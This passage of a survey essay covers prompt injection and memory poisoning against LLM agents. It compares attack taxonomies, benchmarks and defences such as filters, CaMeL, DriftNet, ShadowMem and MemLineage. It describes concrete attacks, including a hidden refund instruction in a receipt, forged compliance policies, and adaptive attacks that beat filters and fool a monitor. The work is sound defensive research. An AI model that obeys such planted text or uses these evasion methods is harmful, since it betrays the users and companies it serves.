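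$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

where $p_i$ is how often the agent chooses option $i$ in the clean environment and $q_i$ is how often it does so after exposure to the attacker's content. $D$ is 0 if the two sets of choices have the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose testers give the office assistant the same 100 requests to mail a document outside the company, first with a clean memory and then at two points during an attack. The numbers are invented.

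| Choice | Clean memory | After 5 planted messages | After 50 planted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the employee to confirm | 80 | 74 | 45 |
| Sends without asking | 10 | 16 | 50 |
| Refuses | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Distance from clean | 0 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

For the last column, the distance is half the sum of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.05, which is 0.40. A change that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A distance of 0.06 could easily be due to chance, because two clean runs would also differ a little. Gradual attacks are therefore hardest to detect early, when there is the least damage to undo.

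The same randomness slightly inflates Arike and colleagues' scores. They count any movement towards the goal as zero and then average over 20 pairs of runs, so an agent that varied at random without drifting would still score above zero. This matters little for their largest scores, which exceed 0.9, but a very small score is weak evidence of drift.

The clean and exposed agents also need to receive the same requests. In the Enron test, rising errors looked like an effect of memory until the researchers ran an agent without memory.

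### Persuasion, bad data or injection?

One can object that these are cases of advertising and forgery rather than prompt injection. A person who reads an advertisement saying that an expensive shirt lasts longer may buy it, and a clerk who finds a forged policy in the company's files will probably follow it. Damianakis and Psounis define an injection as text that the model takes for a high-authority instruction, and a claim about shirts is not an instruction.

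The objection is strongest for MemoryGraft's false records, since an honest mistake in an agent's records could have the same effect. It also has some force for the T-shirt example, because part of the seller's text worked by argument, as advertising does. But the text did displace an instruction to keep costs down, which an attack on an agent's goal has to do.

It is much weaker for the false policy. Ahad and colleagues class their attack as indirect prompt injection, even though the document contains no explicit command and the agents correctly follow what they take to be a rule. The agents obeyed a rule written by someone with no authority to make it, which is also what goes wrong when an assistant obeys a command in a stranger's email. A clerk might also remember where the policy came from or ask a colleague, whereas the agents' store kept no record of its source.

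Ahad and colleagues also rewrote five of their policies as bare commands with the same content. WildGuard blocked four of the five commands on upload, but only 14% of the policies. AprielGuard and the other classifier that had let every policy through each blocked only one command, so the evidence that policy wording hides the attack comes mainly from WildGuard.

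## Attempts to classify the attacks, 2023 to 2026

The oldest way to classify these attacks is by delivery, as either direct or indirect injection. This split suited 2023, when the main surprise was that a web page or an email could carry an attack. Greshake and colleagues refined it by listing delivery methods and aims. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 classification schemes that appeared between 2022 and September 2026 and contain 1,488 categories in total. They found that even the schemes from standards bodies share little beyond the direct/indirect split.

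The schemes multiplied partly because the attacks changed. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and counted 2,521 after merging duplicates. Attacks on a model's safety training fell from 92% of the total in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while attacks that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%. Researchers also kept renaming attacks. GCG, a well-known program for generating jailbreak text, appears under 29 names.

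### Delivery, objective and stage

OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, has ranked prompt injection as the top risk to LLM applications in every edition of its list since 2023. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the 2026 entry, LLM01:2026, sorts injections by how they are delivered, how they spread and how their text is encoded. NIST, the US standards agency, instead sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and capabilities in its 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2. That classification helps a company work out which attackers to worry about, since someone who can only send email has fewer options than someone who can edit the document store.

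The promptware kill chain, a 2026 scheme by Schneier, Nassi and others, classifies attacks by stage. A kill chain is a computer security model that describes an intrusion as a series of steps, and this one has seven. It reflects how attacks had grown from causing a single bad answer to involving several steps. If an attacker's email enters the office assistant's context, leaves a note in its memory and later gets the confidential report sent out, a scheme based on delivery would count one indirect injection, while dividing the attack into stages shows three events that a defender could interrupt.

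Companies use these lists to choose defences, and a label that covers attacks needing different defences can mislead them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes two real incidents that would both count as "insecure plugin design" in OWASP's 2023 list. In one, a malicious tool server called postmark-mcp secretly copied outgoing emails to an attacker. In the other, text in a project's files could make GitHub Copilot run commands on the programmer's computer. The first calls for checking a tool before anyone connects it, and the second for limiting what the agent can do after reading a file.

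Chu's other example is less convincing. Chu argues that three attacks, including PoisonedRAG, need different defences even though they share OWASP's "prompt injection" label. However, the paper's own comparison table lists PoisonedRAG under "training data poisoning". Chu, not OWASP, assigned these labels by choosing the closest fit.

### Chu's layers and classes of time

Chu's alternative, the Layered Attack Surface Model, asks which part of the agent an attack targets and how long the attack takes to work. It was the first of the schemes compared here to give time an axis of its own. There are four classes:

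- **T1, instantaneous.** The payload arrives and does its harm within one call to the model.
- **T2, session-persistent.** The payload stays in the session and takes effect before the session ends.
- **T3, cross-session cumulative.** The agent writes the payload to memory in one session and acts on it in a later one.
- **T4, not bounded by sessions.** This class has two parts. In drift (T4a), harmful behaviour builds up from biased experience, without any single payload. In a dormant attack (T4b), the payload sits in the model's weights or training data until a trigger appears.

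Chu searched for papers published up to April 2026, kept 116, and assigned each to one or more combinations of layer and time, which gave 144 assignments.

| Layer | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation (the trained model) | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| Cognitive (planning and reasoning) | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 25 |
| Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
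| Coordination (between agents) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Ecosystem (tool servers, packages, downloaded models) | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Governance (logs and oversight) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 63 | 42 | 21 | 18 | 144 |

Almost three quarters of the assignments are to T1 or T2, which is consistent with researchers having studied fast attacks first. Chu's main finding concerns the combinations of the bottom three layers with T3 and T4. These account for 9 of the 144 assignments, or 6.3%, and Chu says they contain the most severe threats.

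The corner is sparse, but not surprisingly so. The three layers have 38 assignments in total, and T3 and T4 have 39. If researchers chose their layer and their time class independently, the corner would hold about

$$\frac{38 \times 39}{144} \approx 10.3$$

assignments. So 9 is about what one would expect from a field that pays little attention to those layers and little attention to slow attacks. There is no sign that it avoids the combination. As for severity, Chu coded the papers by layer and time but did not score how much harm each attack does, so the claimed inverse relation between effort and severity is an opinion.

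### Problems with the time classes

Chu coded all the papers alone and ran two checks to see how much this mattered. Recoding the eight most doubtful papers changed the sparse corner's count by at most two. In simulations that randomly dropped or moved assignments, the corner's share stayed between about 5% and 8%. Its sparseness therefore doesn't depend on a few borderline decisions. But Chu acknowledges that random changes can't reveal a consistent bias in how one person applied the rules.

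The bigger problem is that the table counts backdoors and drift together under T4, so it doesn't show how many papers studied drift. Unlike drift, a backdoor in a model's weights has a definite payload and trigger. Chu would also defend against the two differently, examining the model's internals for backdoors and watching its behaviour over many sessions for drift, and warns that confusing them produces controls that address neither.

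Time isn't really a separate axis either. A payload counts as T3 only if the agent writes it to memory, and as T4b only if it is in the weights or the training data. Suppose two copies of the office assistant both wait for the employee to mention her taxes and then email an attacker, one because of a stored note and the other because of tampered training. Chu puts them in different time classes, even though they behave identically, because their payloads are in different places, which the layers already record.

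Chu also measures time from when the attacker's payload enters, but doesn't specify whether that means when the attacker plants it or when the model first reads it. EchoLeak was instantaneous if timed from when the model read the payload. It was slow if timed from planting, but it still can't be T3 because the agent wrote nothing to its memory. Chu lists PoisonedRAG as T3, although its passages take effect in the first answer that draws on them.

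### A theorem about defences

Chu uses the layers to argue that a defence at one layer can't detect an attack at another. Suppose a defence reads only layer $i$, while an attack $a$ puts its payload only in a different layer $j$ and changes nothing elsewhere. If $D$ is the event that the defence raises an alarm, then

$$P(D \mid a) = P(D \mid \text{no attack})$$

The proof is that the attack doesn't alter anything the defence reads, so the defence receives the same input, on average, with or without the attack and can't do better than chance.

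This is correct, but it follows almost entirely from the assumptions. Chu says they are not restrictive, because most deployed defences read only one layer. The assumptions about attacks are harder to justify. The survey illustrates three attack sequences and describes each as crossing at least two layers. One starts with text in a tool's output, moves into memory and ends as a failure of oversight. The theorem doesn't cover such an attack, as stated in the paper's appendix, and a defence at any of those layers might catch it.

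The layers are also less separate in a working agent than in Chu's model. Retrieved memories, tool results and messages from other agents all enter one context, so a filter that checks the whole context just before it reaches the language model would cover text from at least three of Chu's layers. Chu's model still supports only the ordinary advice that a company shouldn't expect a check on users' messages to stop an attack that arrives through a tool.

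Chu's survey also contradicts its own table on defences. Seven of the 28 combinations have no published defence, and Chu says three of the seven contain documented attacks, but the table above has papers in six. One of these six combinations, T4 attacks against the trained model, has six papers, including studies of backdoors.

### Do benchmarks cover slow attacks?

Chu also reports that no agent-security benchmark tests T3 or T4 attacks, which would mean that nobody can tell whether defences against them are improving. The claim is based on ten benchmarks, dated 2023 to 2025. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of eight kinds of backdoor that was presented at a 2025 conference, is arguably an exception. The survey describes it and counts it under T4, but leaves it out of the ten.

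The claim is now out of date. AgentLAB, from February 2026, includes memory poisoning and gradual changes to an agent's goal. MemoryDojo follows a payload through up to 60 task sessions. Chu recommended at least five session changes between planting a payload and testing for its effect, and Piet and colleagues put 100 harmless sessions in between. Drift is still poorly covered, because none of these tests follows gradual changes in behaviour over the hundreds of sessions that Chu thinks are needed to detect them.

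Iyer and colleagues audited benchmarks using a grid of four targets and six techniques. The targets are bypassing safety training, hijacking the system or its tools, extracting information and disrupting the service. Each technique corresponds to a defence that it gets around. For example, obfuscation gets past input filters, and indirect injection exploits the lack of a boundary between trusted and untrusted content. They placed three benchmarks on the grid, the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench and the agent benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Together these cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. Adding three more jailbreak benchmarks still left the row for service disruption empty.

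InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy the same two cells, and HarmBench shares no cells with either. The audit therefore overstates its finding when it says that the three benchmarks don't overlap anywhere.

One of those two cells, for attacks that extract information through indirect injection, has no entries in the researchers' list of 507 attack types and methods, even though EchoLeak fits it exactly. The researchers presumably filed such attacks under tool hijacking, which has 45 of the 49 indirect-injection entries. An attack that steals data by misusing a tool fits both rows, and the benchmarks and the literature seem to put such attacks in different ones.

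The researchers tested their coding more thoroughly than Chu did. People who checked 200 of the language model's classifications judged 92% of them correct. When a second model classified the same 200 attacks, it chose the same target 94.5% of the time but the same cell only 80.5% of the time. Deciding what an attacker wants was apparently easier than deciding which defence the attack gets around. The grid has no axis for time, and it excludes attacks on training.

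### Six labels for each attack

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) labels each attack on six axes: its source, the component it targets, its mechanism, its timing, the harm it causes and what the attacker knows. Three of these correspond roughly to where an attack enters, when it takes effect and what it changes. An attack can have several labels on the same axis, so a slow attack that starts with a user's message and continues through memory needs no special treatment.

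BLINDSPOT is both a classification scheme and a benchmark. It has 22 families of attack and 35 scenarios in areas such as finance, software operations and office work. It runs each family only in scenarios where the attack makes sense; reusing an expired approval, for instance, requires a scenario with approvals. A language model plays the user and adapts each message to the agent's replies. The agent's tools change a simulated environment, so a program can check, for example, whether the agent actually shared a file or only said it did. The runs average 14.7 turns.

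The researchers also test matching harmless requests, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise look safe. In one pair, the user asks the agent to share a confidential report with an outsider who has no approval, then with a colleague who is allowed to see it. The table shows results for some of the 13 models, in per cent.

| Model | Unsafe act within one turn | Unsafe act in a full run | Unsafe act when the attacker can't see replies | Harmless tasks completed |
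|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 2 | 1 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 7 | 3 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 22 | 11 | 84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 41 | 25 | 69 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 58 | 37 | 61 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 were almost equally safe, but Opus completed far fewer of the harmless tasks. Mistral Large 3 did badly on both safety and harmless tasks, so its frequent refusals of harmless requests did not make it safe.

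Letting the attacker read the replies raised the rate of unsafe acts for every model, and at least doubled it for the first four in the table. This suggests that extra attempts may not be the only reason long attacks succeed.

The rise from one turn to a full run is weaker evidence that long conversations make agents more likely to fail. In the gradual attacks, the simulated user is told to make only legitimate requests before introducing the harmful one, so the low first-turn rate is partly a result of the test design. Asif and colleagues also report that it took until turn 11 for half of all failures to occur, but that figure is based on only 16 unsafe runs.

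Some of the results contradict each other. For four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, the share of runs in which the agent first refused and later did something unsafe is larger than the share in which it did anything unsafe at all (6% and 4% for Opus), although both are supposed to be shares of the same attacked runs.

The timing labels have problems too. The text counts nine families with delayed effects and four with persistent ones, while the full list labels one of each. No family has the "cross-session" label. The published results aren't broken down by timing, so they don't yet show which timing is most dangerous. The closest breakdown is by five broad groups, in which attacks that combine several tool calls succeeded most often against every model. That agrees with AgentLAB's results for tool chaining.

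### Sorting by how the text is built

PIAtlas, a taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, classifies attacks only by how the text is constructed to make the model comply. It leaves out how an attack arrives, what it targets and how the attacker found it.

They argue that an attacker can change the channel, the topic and most of the wording and still be using the same trick. A message that pretends to come from the system exploits the same weakness whether it arrives in an email, a tool's description or a stored memory. On this view, poisoned tool servers and poisoned memories are new channels for familiar tricks, and a scheme based on channels will need a new category whenever developers connect agents to something new.

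They derive the classes by holding the request fixed, for instance that an assistant should email some meeting notes to an outsider, and listing what else in the text the attacker could change. The list has six items. The table shows how often each class occurs in 4,663 attack templates from benchmarks and in a sample of 4,000 from the LLMail-Inject contest. A template can belong to several classes.

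| Class | What it changes | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read it | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

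People attacking a live defence in the contest disguised their text and faked its source far more often than the benchmark templates do. InjecAgent's templates mainly use two of the classes, and AgentDojo's use four. A list of channels would not have shown this difference, which is a practical argument for the scheme. The contest involved only email, though, and attackers on other systems may prefer other methods.

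A language model assigned the labels. One of the two authors checked 300 of them without seeing the model's answers, and its labels and the author's agreed closely. The authors also tested whether a program could recover the classes by grouping templates with similar text, without using the labels. The groups matched the labels better than chance, and better than sorting the templates by benchmark did. But templates from different benchmarks almost never landed in the same group, even when they used identical techniques (0.3% of such pairs, against 15% of random pairs). The groups seem to reflect each benchmark's writing style as much as how the attacks are constructed.

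Leaving delivery out of a classification is hardest to justify for real incidents. All 13 incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined involved instruction manipulation, usually with little else. They concede that in many of them the delivery mattered most, such as a comment that human reviewers couldn't see or an image link that carried data out.

PIAtlas also has no category for some of the most effective attacks. It covers only injections that contain an instruction, which excludes PoisonedRAG's false statements and backdoors in a model's weights. It gives a note that takes effect after three weeks in memory the same label as one that takes effect immediately. The scheme is useful for writing a filter or generating attacks to train a model on, but a company can't use it to decide which of its assistant's inputs to distrust or how far back to search after a leak.

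### The six families on one grid

The grid below places the six families, with examples, by where the attacker's text first enters and how long it takes to have an effect once it is in the context or the model. A dash means that no attack described so far is a clear example.

| First surface | Immediate | Later in the session | In a later session | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Direct injection (a plain override) | Trajectory steering (intent hijacking) | Dormant trigger (MINJA's queries) | Semantic drift (MemIncept's ordinary-looking requests) |
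| Web pages, emails and documents | Retrieval poisoning (PoisonedRAG, EchoLeak); semantic drift (the false compliance policy) | Trajectory steering (task injection); dormant trigger (Rehberger's delayed command to Gemini) | Dormant trigger (the email in *Trojan Hippo*) | Semantic drift (biased product pages) |
| Tool results and descriptions | Tool-output manipulation (InjecAgent) | Tool-output manipulation (conditional instructions in ChatGPT apps) | Dormant trigger (MemoryDojo's payloads) | – |
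| Memory, if the attacker can write to it directly | Retrieval poisoning (AgentPoison's records) | – | – | – |
| Training data or weights | – | – | Dormant trigger (Sleeper Agents, BadAgent) | – |

Only direct injection fits in one cell, and the families are named after different features of an attack. "Direct injection", "retrieval poisoning" and "tool-output manipulation" refer to where the text comes in. "Dormant trigger" refers to when the attack takes effect, which is why that family runs down a column. "Semantic drift" refers mainly to what changes (the agent's goals, beliefs or standards). "Trajectory steering" refers to both a method (a series of acceptable-looking steps) and an aim (one particular harmful act).

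This produces some odd results. The false compliance policy that Ahad and colleagues planted is called drift, but it is in the first column because agents usually adopted it at once. Most dormant triggers are stored in memory, but few enter there directly. The text normally arrives in an email or a tool result, and the agent itself saves it there. The distinction between retrieval poisoning and tool-output manipulation is also partly a convention, since search is a tool and the passages it finds are its output.

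One of Chu's invented cases shows how much the labels can differ. A company runs a customer-support agent that has a memory and can issue refunds. A customer reports a missing refund and attaches a receipt. The receipt contains an instruction, in microscopic print, to remember that a certain customer's refunds over $500 should be approved without checks. The agent summarises the complaint, stores the instruction with the summary and replies normally. When someone requests a $2,000 refund six weeks later, the agent retrieves the instruction and pays the refund.

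The injection is direct if the customer wrote the hidden text, because the attacker and the user are then the same person. It is indirect if the customer unknowingly passed on a receipt that someone else had doctored, even though the agent would see the same file. Under Chu's classification, the attack crosses layers, moving from the document into memory and then to the refund tool. PIAtlas would record a plain instruction and ignore both the tiny print, which counts as delivery, and the six-week delay. The closest family in BLINDSPOT is memory poisoning, with the timing labelled "persistent" and "staged".

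The case belongs in the first or second row of the grid, depending on who wrote the text, but the column is the same either way. It is a dormant trigger because it changes a stored rule first and an action later. Although it alters the agent's standards for approving refunds, it isn't semantic drift, because a single planted instruction causes the whole change.

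## Which defences work against which surface and timing, 2024 to 2026

Defenders can use an attack's surface to decide which text to distrust, and its timing to decide how much of the agent's history to check. A defence that reads only one channel can't detect an attack confined to another, which Chu states formally as a theorem.

A defence's success depends just as much on whether the attacker is the user, since many defences trust the user's request, and on whether the attacker can revise an attack that fails.

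### Filtering and marking untrusted text

The simplest defences act on text as it enters the context. A filter is usually a small classifier that reads each tool result and blocks it if it looks like an injection. Marking leaves the text in place but helps the model tell it apart from instructions. The harness can put delimiters around tool outputs, a method called Spotlighting, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, which is called prompt sandwiching. These defences are suited to stopping attacks that contain an instruction and take effect immediately.

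Filters work best when their training data resembles what agents read. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) retested openly available filters on two agent benchmarks in October. Four caught more than half of the injections on each benchmark with almost no false alarms. The best two, Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, caught more than 70%. A filter's false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict its false alarms on tool outputs, so a company would need to test a filter on its own agent's data.

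A badly matched filter can greatly reduce an agent's usefulness. Wang and colleagues, who developed the trajectory monitor ShadowMem, compared several defences on an agent running on GPT-4o mini. AgentDojo's own injection detector cut the average success rate of five attacks from 49.3% to 11.4%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 62.2% to 24.3%. Spotlighting had little effect on harmless tasks, but the attacks still succeeded 46.1% of the time.

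Good results on public benchmarks may also reflect weak benchmarks more than a strong defence. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) cites a study in which a simple filter reduced attack success to zero on four public benchmarks. The study concluded that the benchmarks needed strengthening.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, showed how much published results depended on fixed attacks. The paper tested 12 defences against injections and jailbreaks with an attack chosen to suit each one. Published attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero.

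The researchers used three automated methods to attack the defences. One calculates from the model's internals which changes to a text would help the attack, one trains a language model to write better attacks, and one has a language model keep varying the most promising attempts. All three repeatedly propose texts, score the results and use the scores to improve the next batch. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

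The table gives the results of automated attacks on the main defences against injection.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marks text or repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
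| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two marking methods and 2% against MetaSecAlign. MELON's second run replaces the user's request with a harmless summarising task. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, MELON attributes them to something in the tool output. An attacker who knows this can write text that makes the agent behave differently in the two runs.

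Some successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's own task required. Repeating the user's request does little to stop these attacks. Many of the attack texts also read like ordinary workplace notes, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block many real notes. The researchers gave a subset of scenarios to both the contestants and the automated search. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario in that subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

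The study assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, access to the filter's confidence score. Someone who emails a stranger's office assistant has no such feedback. The results therefore show that these defences fail against a determined attacker who can practise on them, not that most injections get through. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters to stop unsophisticated attacks. Models have also changed since the study. Developers' published injection rates have fallen as training on the instruction hierarchy has improved, though these rates are averages.

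### Separating control from data

Unlike the 12 defences, CaMeL, a 2025 design, changes what untrusted text can do. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, it takes both the control flow (which tools run, and in what order) and the data flow (which result goes into which tool) from the user's request, so untrusted data can never alter the program.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarise this week's emails from a supplier. The resulting program searches the inbox, summarises what it finds and shows her the summary. If one of the emails contains an instruction to send out the confidential report, the report isn't sent, because the program has no step that sends mail. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack, so better wording doesn't help the attacker.

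An attacker can still influence the values that go into a fixed program. If the employee asks the assistant to mail the report to the address in the auditors' latest email, the program will include a step that sends the report to an address taken from outside text. An attacker who forges an email from the auditors can choose that address without changing the program.

Information-flow tracking deals with this case. Every value carries a label that records how confidential it is and whether it came from a trusted source, and anything computed from that value inherits the label. Before a tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. The office assistant's policy might forbid sending a confidential report to an address from an outside email. Fides, an agent planner, enforces these labels.

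These designs reduce an agent's usefulness most when the right next step depends on what the outside text says. For example, no program written in advance can carry out "do what Maria asks in her email". Such requests may be common, since the benchmark AgentDyn notes that most third-party instructions an agent meets in practice are harmless and helpful.

The comparison by Wang and colleagues included IPIGuard, which builds a graph of permitted tool calls from the user's task before the agent reads any untrusted content. On three models, IPIGuard cut average attack success from between 49% and 59% to about 1%, but the share of harmless tasks the agents completed fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. None of the attacks was designed to beat IPIGuard.

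Several kinds of attack remain possible even if the separation works perfectly:

- **A malicious user.** The program comes from the user's request, so the design does nothing against direct injection or against a user who steers the agent step by step. The company has to check in ordinary code what each user is allowed to do.
- **False facts.** PoisonedRAG's passages make the assistant give a wrong answer without adding or changing a step.
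- **Biased choices.** A shopping agent that has to pick a shirt must read the product pages, and a seller's false claims can affect its choice within an unchanged program.
- **Malicious tool descriptions.** The planner needs to know what the tools do, so it probably reads their descriptions before it fixes the program.
- **Memories in the agent's own words.** A label can disappear when the agent summarises an outside text and saves the summary.

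### Detecting delayed and partial hijacks

Another approach is to look for signs of an attack in the record of the agent's actions. To train detectors, Pinjari and Saint-Germain built the AgentDrift dataset, which contains 12,536 synthetic runs written by Llama 3.3. The runs cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work, and 5,536 of them contain a successful injection. These include full hijacks, where every step after the injection serves the attacker, and partial hijacks, where the agent takes one or two harmful steps and then returns to its task. In delayed hijacks, the agent continues with the user's task and acts on the injection some steps later. Each attack takes place within one run of at most 11 steps, so the dataset doesn't cover attacks that wait in memory for a later session.

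In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small detector on this data. An existing language encoder turns each step, including the tool's result and the agent's stated reasoning, into a vector. Four extra numbers record whether the agent's action involves email or web addresses, particularly ones outside the user's known contacts. A small neural network then compares the steps with one another, classifies the whole run, and labels each step as harmless, the point where an injection entered, a hijacked action, or an injection the agent resisted.

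DriftNet was compared with a much simpler detector that used six surface features, such as the number of outside recipients and matches with a list of 26 suspicious keywords. The test tasks did not appear in the training data.

| Type of hijack | Test runs | Caught by surface features | Caught by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |

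DriftNet also raised fewer false alarms, flagging 1.5% of harmless runs compared with 9.0% for the simple detector. In 98.7% of the attacked runs, it identified exactly where the injection entered, so an investigator would know which source to distrust and which actions to undo. As tested, it reads the log only after a run has finished, so it can't stop a report from going out.

The simple detector's results are good evidence that timing matters. A full hijack is easier to detect from surface features than a single harmful action among normal ones, because it produces many more suspicious actions.

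DriftNet's high scores are harder to interpret because the synthetic runs contain accidental clues. Each run has an invented setting with its own user, company and contacts, and each setting recurs mostly in one category of run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that looking up the setting alone distinguished attacked runs from the rest with 86.9% accuracy.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found more such clues. For example, the text "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless runs in the training data and in under 5% of the attacked ones. DriftNet's original code was not public, so they also built their own version of its design and tested it on recorded AgentDojo runs. They measured the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

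| Detector | Training data | Score on AgentDrift | Score on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues' version of DriftNet | AgentDrift | 0.998 | 0.481 |
| The same design | AgentDojo | – | 0.956 |
| AlignmentCheck, running on Llama 3.3 | Neither | 0.856 | 0.930 |

The design can be trained to detect hijacks in either set of runs, but training it on the synthetic runs was useless for detecting hijacks in the others. The original DriftNet might do better, though its developers don't claim that it works beyond this data. It may also be easy to evade. When Abbasi and colleagues lengthened the attackers' text, their version caught 53% of attacked runs, down from 80%. They didn't check whether the longer attacks would still fool an agent.

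Meta's AlignmentCheck has a language model check whether the agent's newest step serves a purpose that did not come from the user. It needs no training on logs. The model receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, but no tool results, so text planted in those results cannot influence it directly. Meta evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo during development, so its score there may be somewhat inflated.

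### ShadowMem and long attacks

AlignmentCheck rereads the whole history at every step, which becomes expensive in a long run. ShadowMem instead keeps a short running note of the facts that matter for security. Before each action, a memory manager $M$ updates the note and a judge $J$ decides whether the action may go ahead:

$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1}), \qquad d_t = J(a_t \mid m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the note, $s_{t-1}$ is the previous step with its result and any new user message, $a_t$ is the agent's proposed action, and $d_t$ is the decision to approve or reject it. One small open model, Qwen3-4B, serves as both the manager and the judge. In training, the manager gets credit for the judge's next decision and later ones, so it learns to keep details that matter only several steps later.

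One of the test cases is nearly the same as the running example. A malicious user asks the agent to find a confidential strategy document, look up a contact at another company, and then email the document to that contact. The note records that the document is confidential and then that the contact is an outsider. The judge approves the first two steps and blocks the email.

Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem on STAC's tool-chaining attacks, with GPT-5.1 as the agent.

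| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Trained judge reading the full history | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Note and judge, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| ShadowMem | 8.3% | 94.4% |

The untrained judge rejected everything. The note seems to help, but the samples are small. The attack rates in this table are all multiples of 1/24, so 8.3% is probably two successful attacks and 16.7% is probably four. Only 18 harmless tasks were left for testing after training.

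The researchers also attacked ShadowMem adaptively, which few developers of such monitors have done. Attackers who knew its design raised the success rate to at most 12.5%. The rate rose to 25.0% when a strong coding agent rewrote the attacks after reading the monitor's notes and its reasons for each rejection. One successful attack gave an innocent explanation in advance for every fact the monitor's note would record. Nothing in the run contradicted the explanation, so ShadowMem accepted it. To catch such an attack, the office assistant would have to check the story with someone else, such as the document's owner.

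ShadowMem also worked against outsiders who plant a series of injections and adapt them during the run. On three models chosen because they are easy to inject, it cut the attackers' success rate from over 90% to zero, and the agents completed at most 3 percentage points fewer harmless tasks. Wang and colleagues say ShadowMem is not meant to handle memory poisoning or goal drift.

### Tracing memories back to their sources

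Defending against memory poisoning requires a record that lasts longer than one run. A cryptographic signature on each memory shows who wrote it and stops an outsider from adding entries directly. But in most of the memory attacks described earlier, the agent itself saved the harmful note, so the note would carry a valid signature.

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) focuses on the hardest version of this problem, in which the attacker plants only material that leads the agent to write the harmful instruction itself when it summarises. For example, several supplier documents might mention in passing that an outside archive receives copies of reports. The assistant then notes that reports should be copied to the archive, and signs the note as its own. According to Ouyang and Hou, planners such as Fides don't carry their labels across this step.

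MemLineage therefore records each memory's ancestry as well as its author. When the agent saves an entry, the system lists the earlier entries that were in the context and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new one. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted text to 3 for outside text. A new entry $c$ takes the worst level among the parents that influenced it strongly:

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

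where $P_c$ is the set of parents, $w(p,c)$ is a parent's weight, $\tau$ is the threshold for strong influence, and the bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.3 and a supplier's document has level 3. If it influenced the assistant's summary with a weight of 0.9, the summary gets level 3 as well. So does a later note that draws on the summary with a weight of 0.6, even though the document itself is long gone from the context.

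The assistant may still read and use such a note. But if the note leads it to attempt a sensitive action, such as mailing a report, a separate program can block the action or ask the employee. The program can also replace the recipient's address with one from a trusted source. This replacement also works against false facts, as long as they end up in a sensitive action.

The weak point is the weights. In one of Ouyang and Hou's test settings, the weight starts at 0.9 and shrinks by a factor of 0.7 each time the agent rewrites the material. The fifth weight is then

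$$0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$$

which is below a threshold of 0.3. If no parent passes the threshold, the system treats the new entry as fully trusted, so the attacker's material is clean after five rewrites. A lower threshold would keep the trail but cast suspicion on more harmless notes. In one version another language model assigns the weights, and an attacker might manage to influence that model as well.

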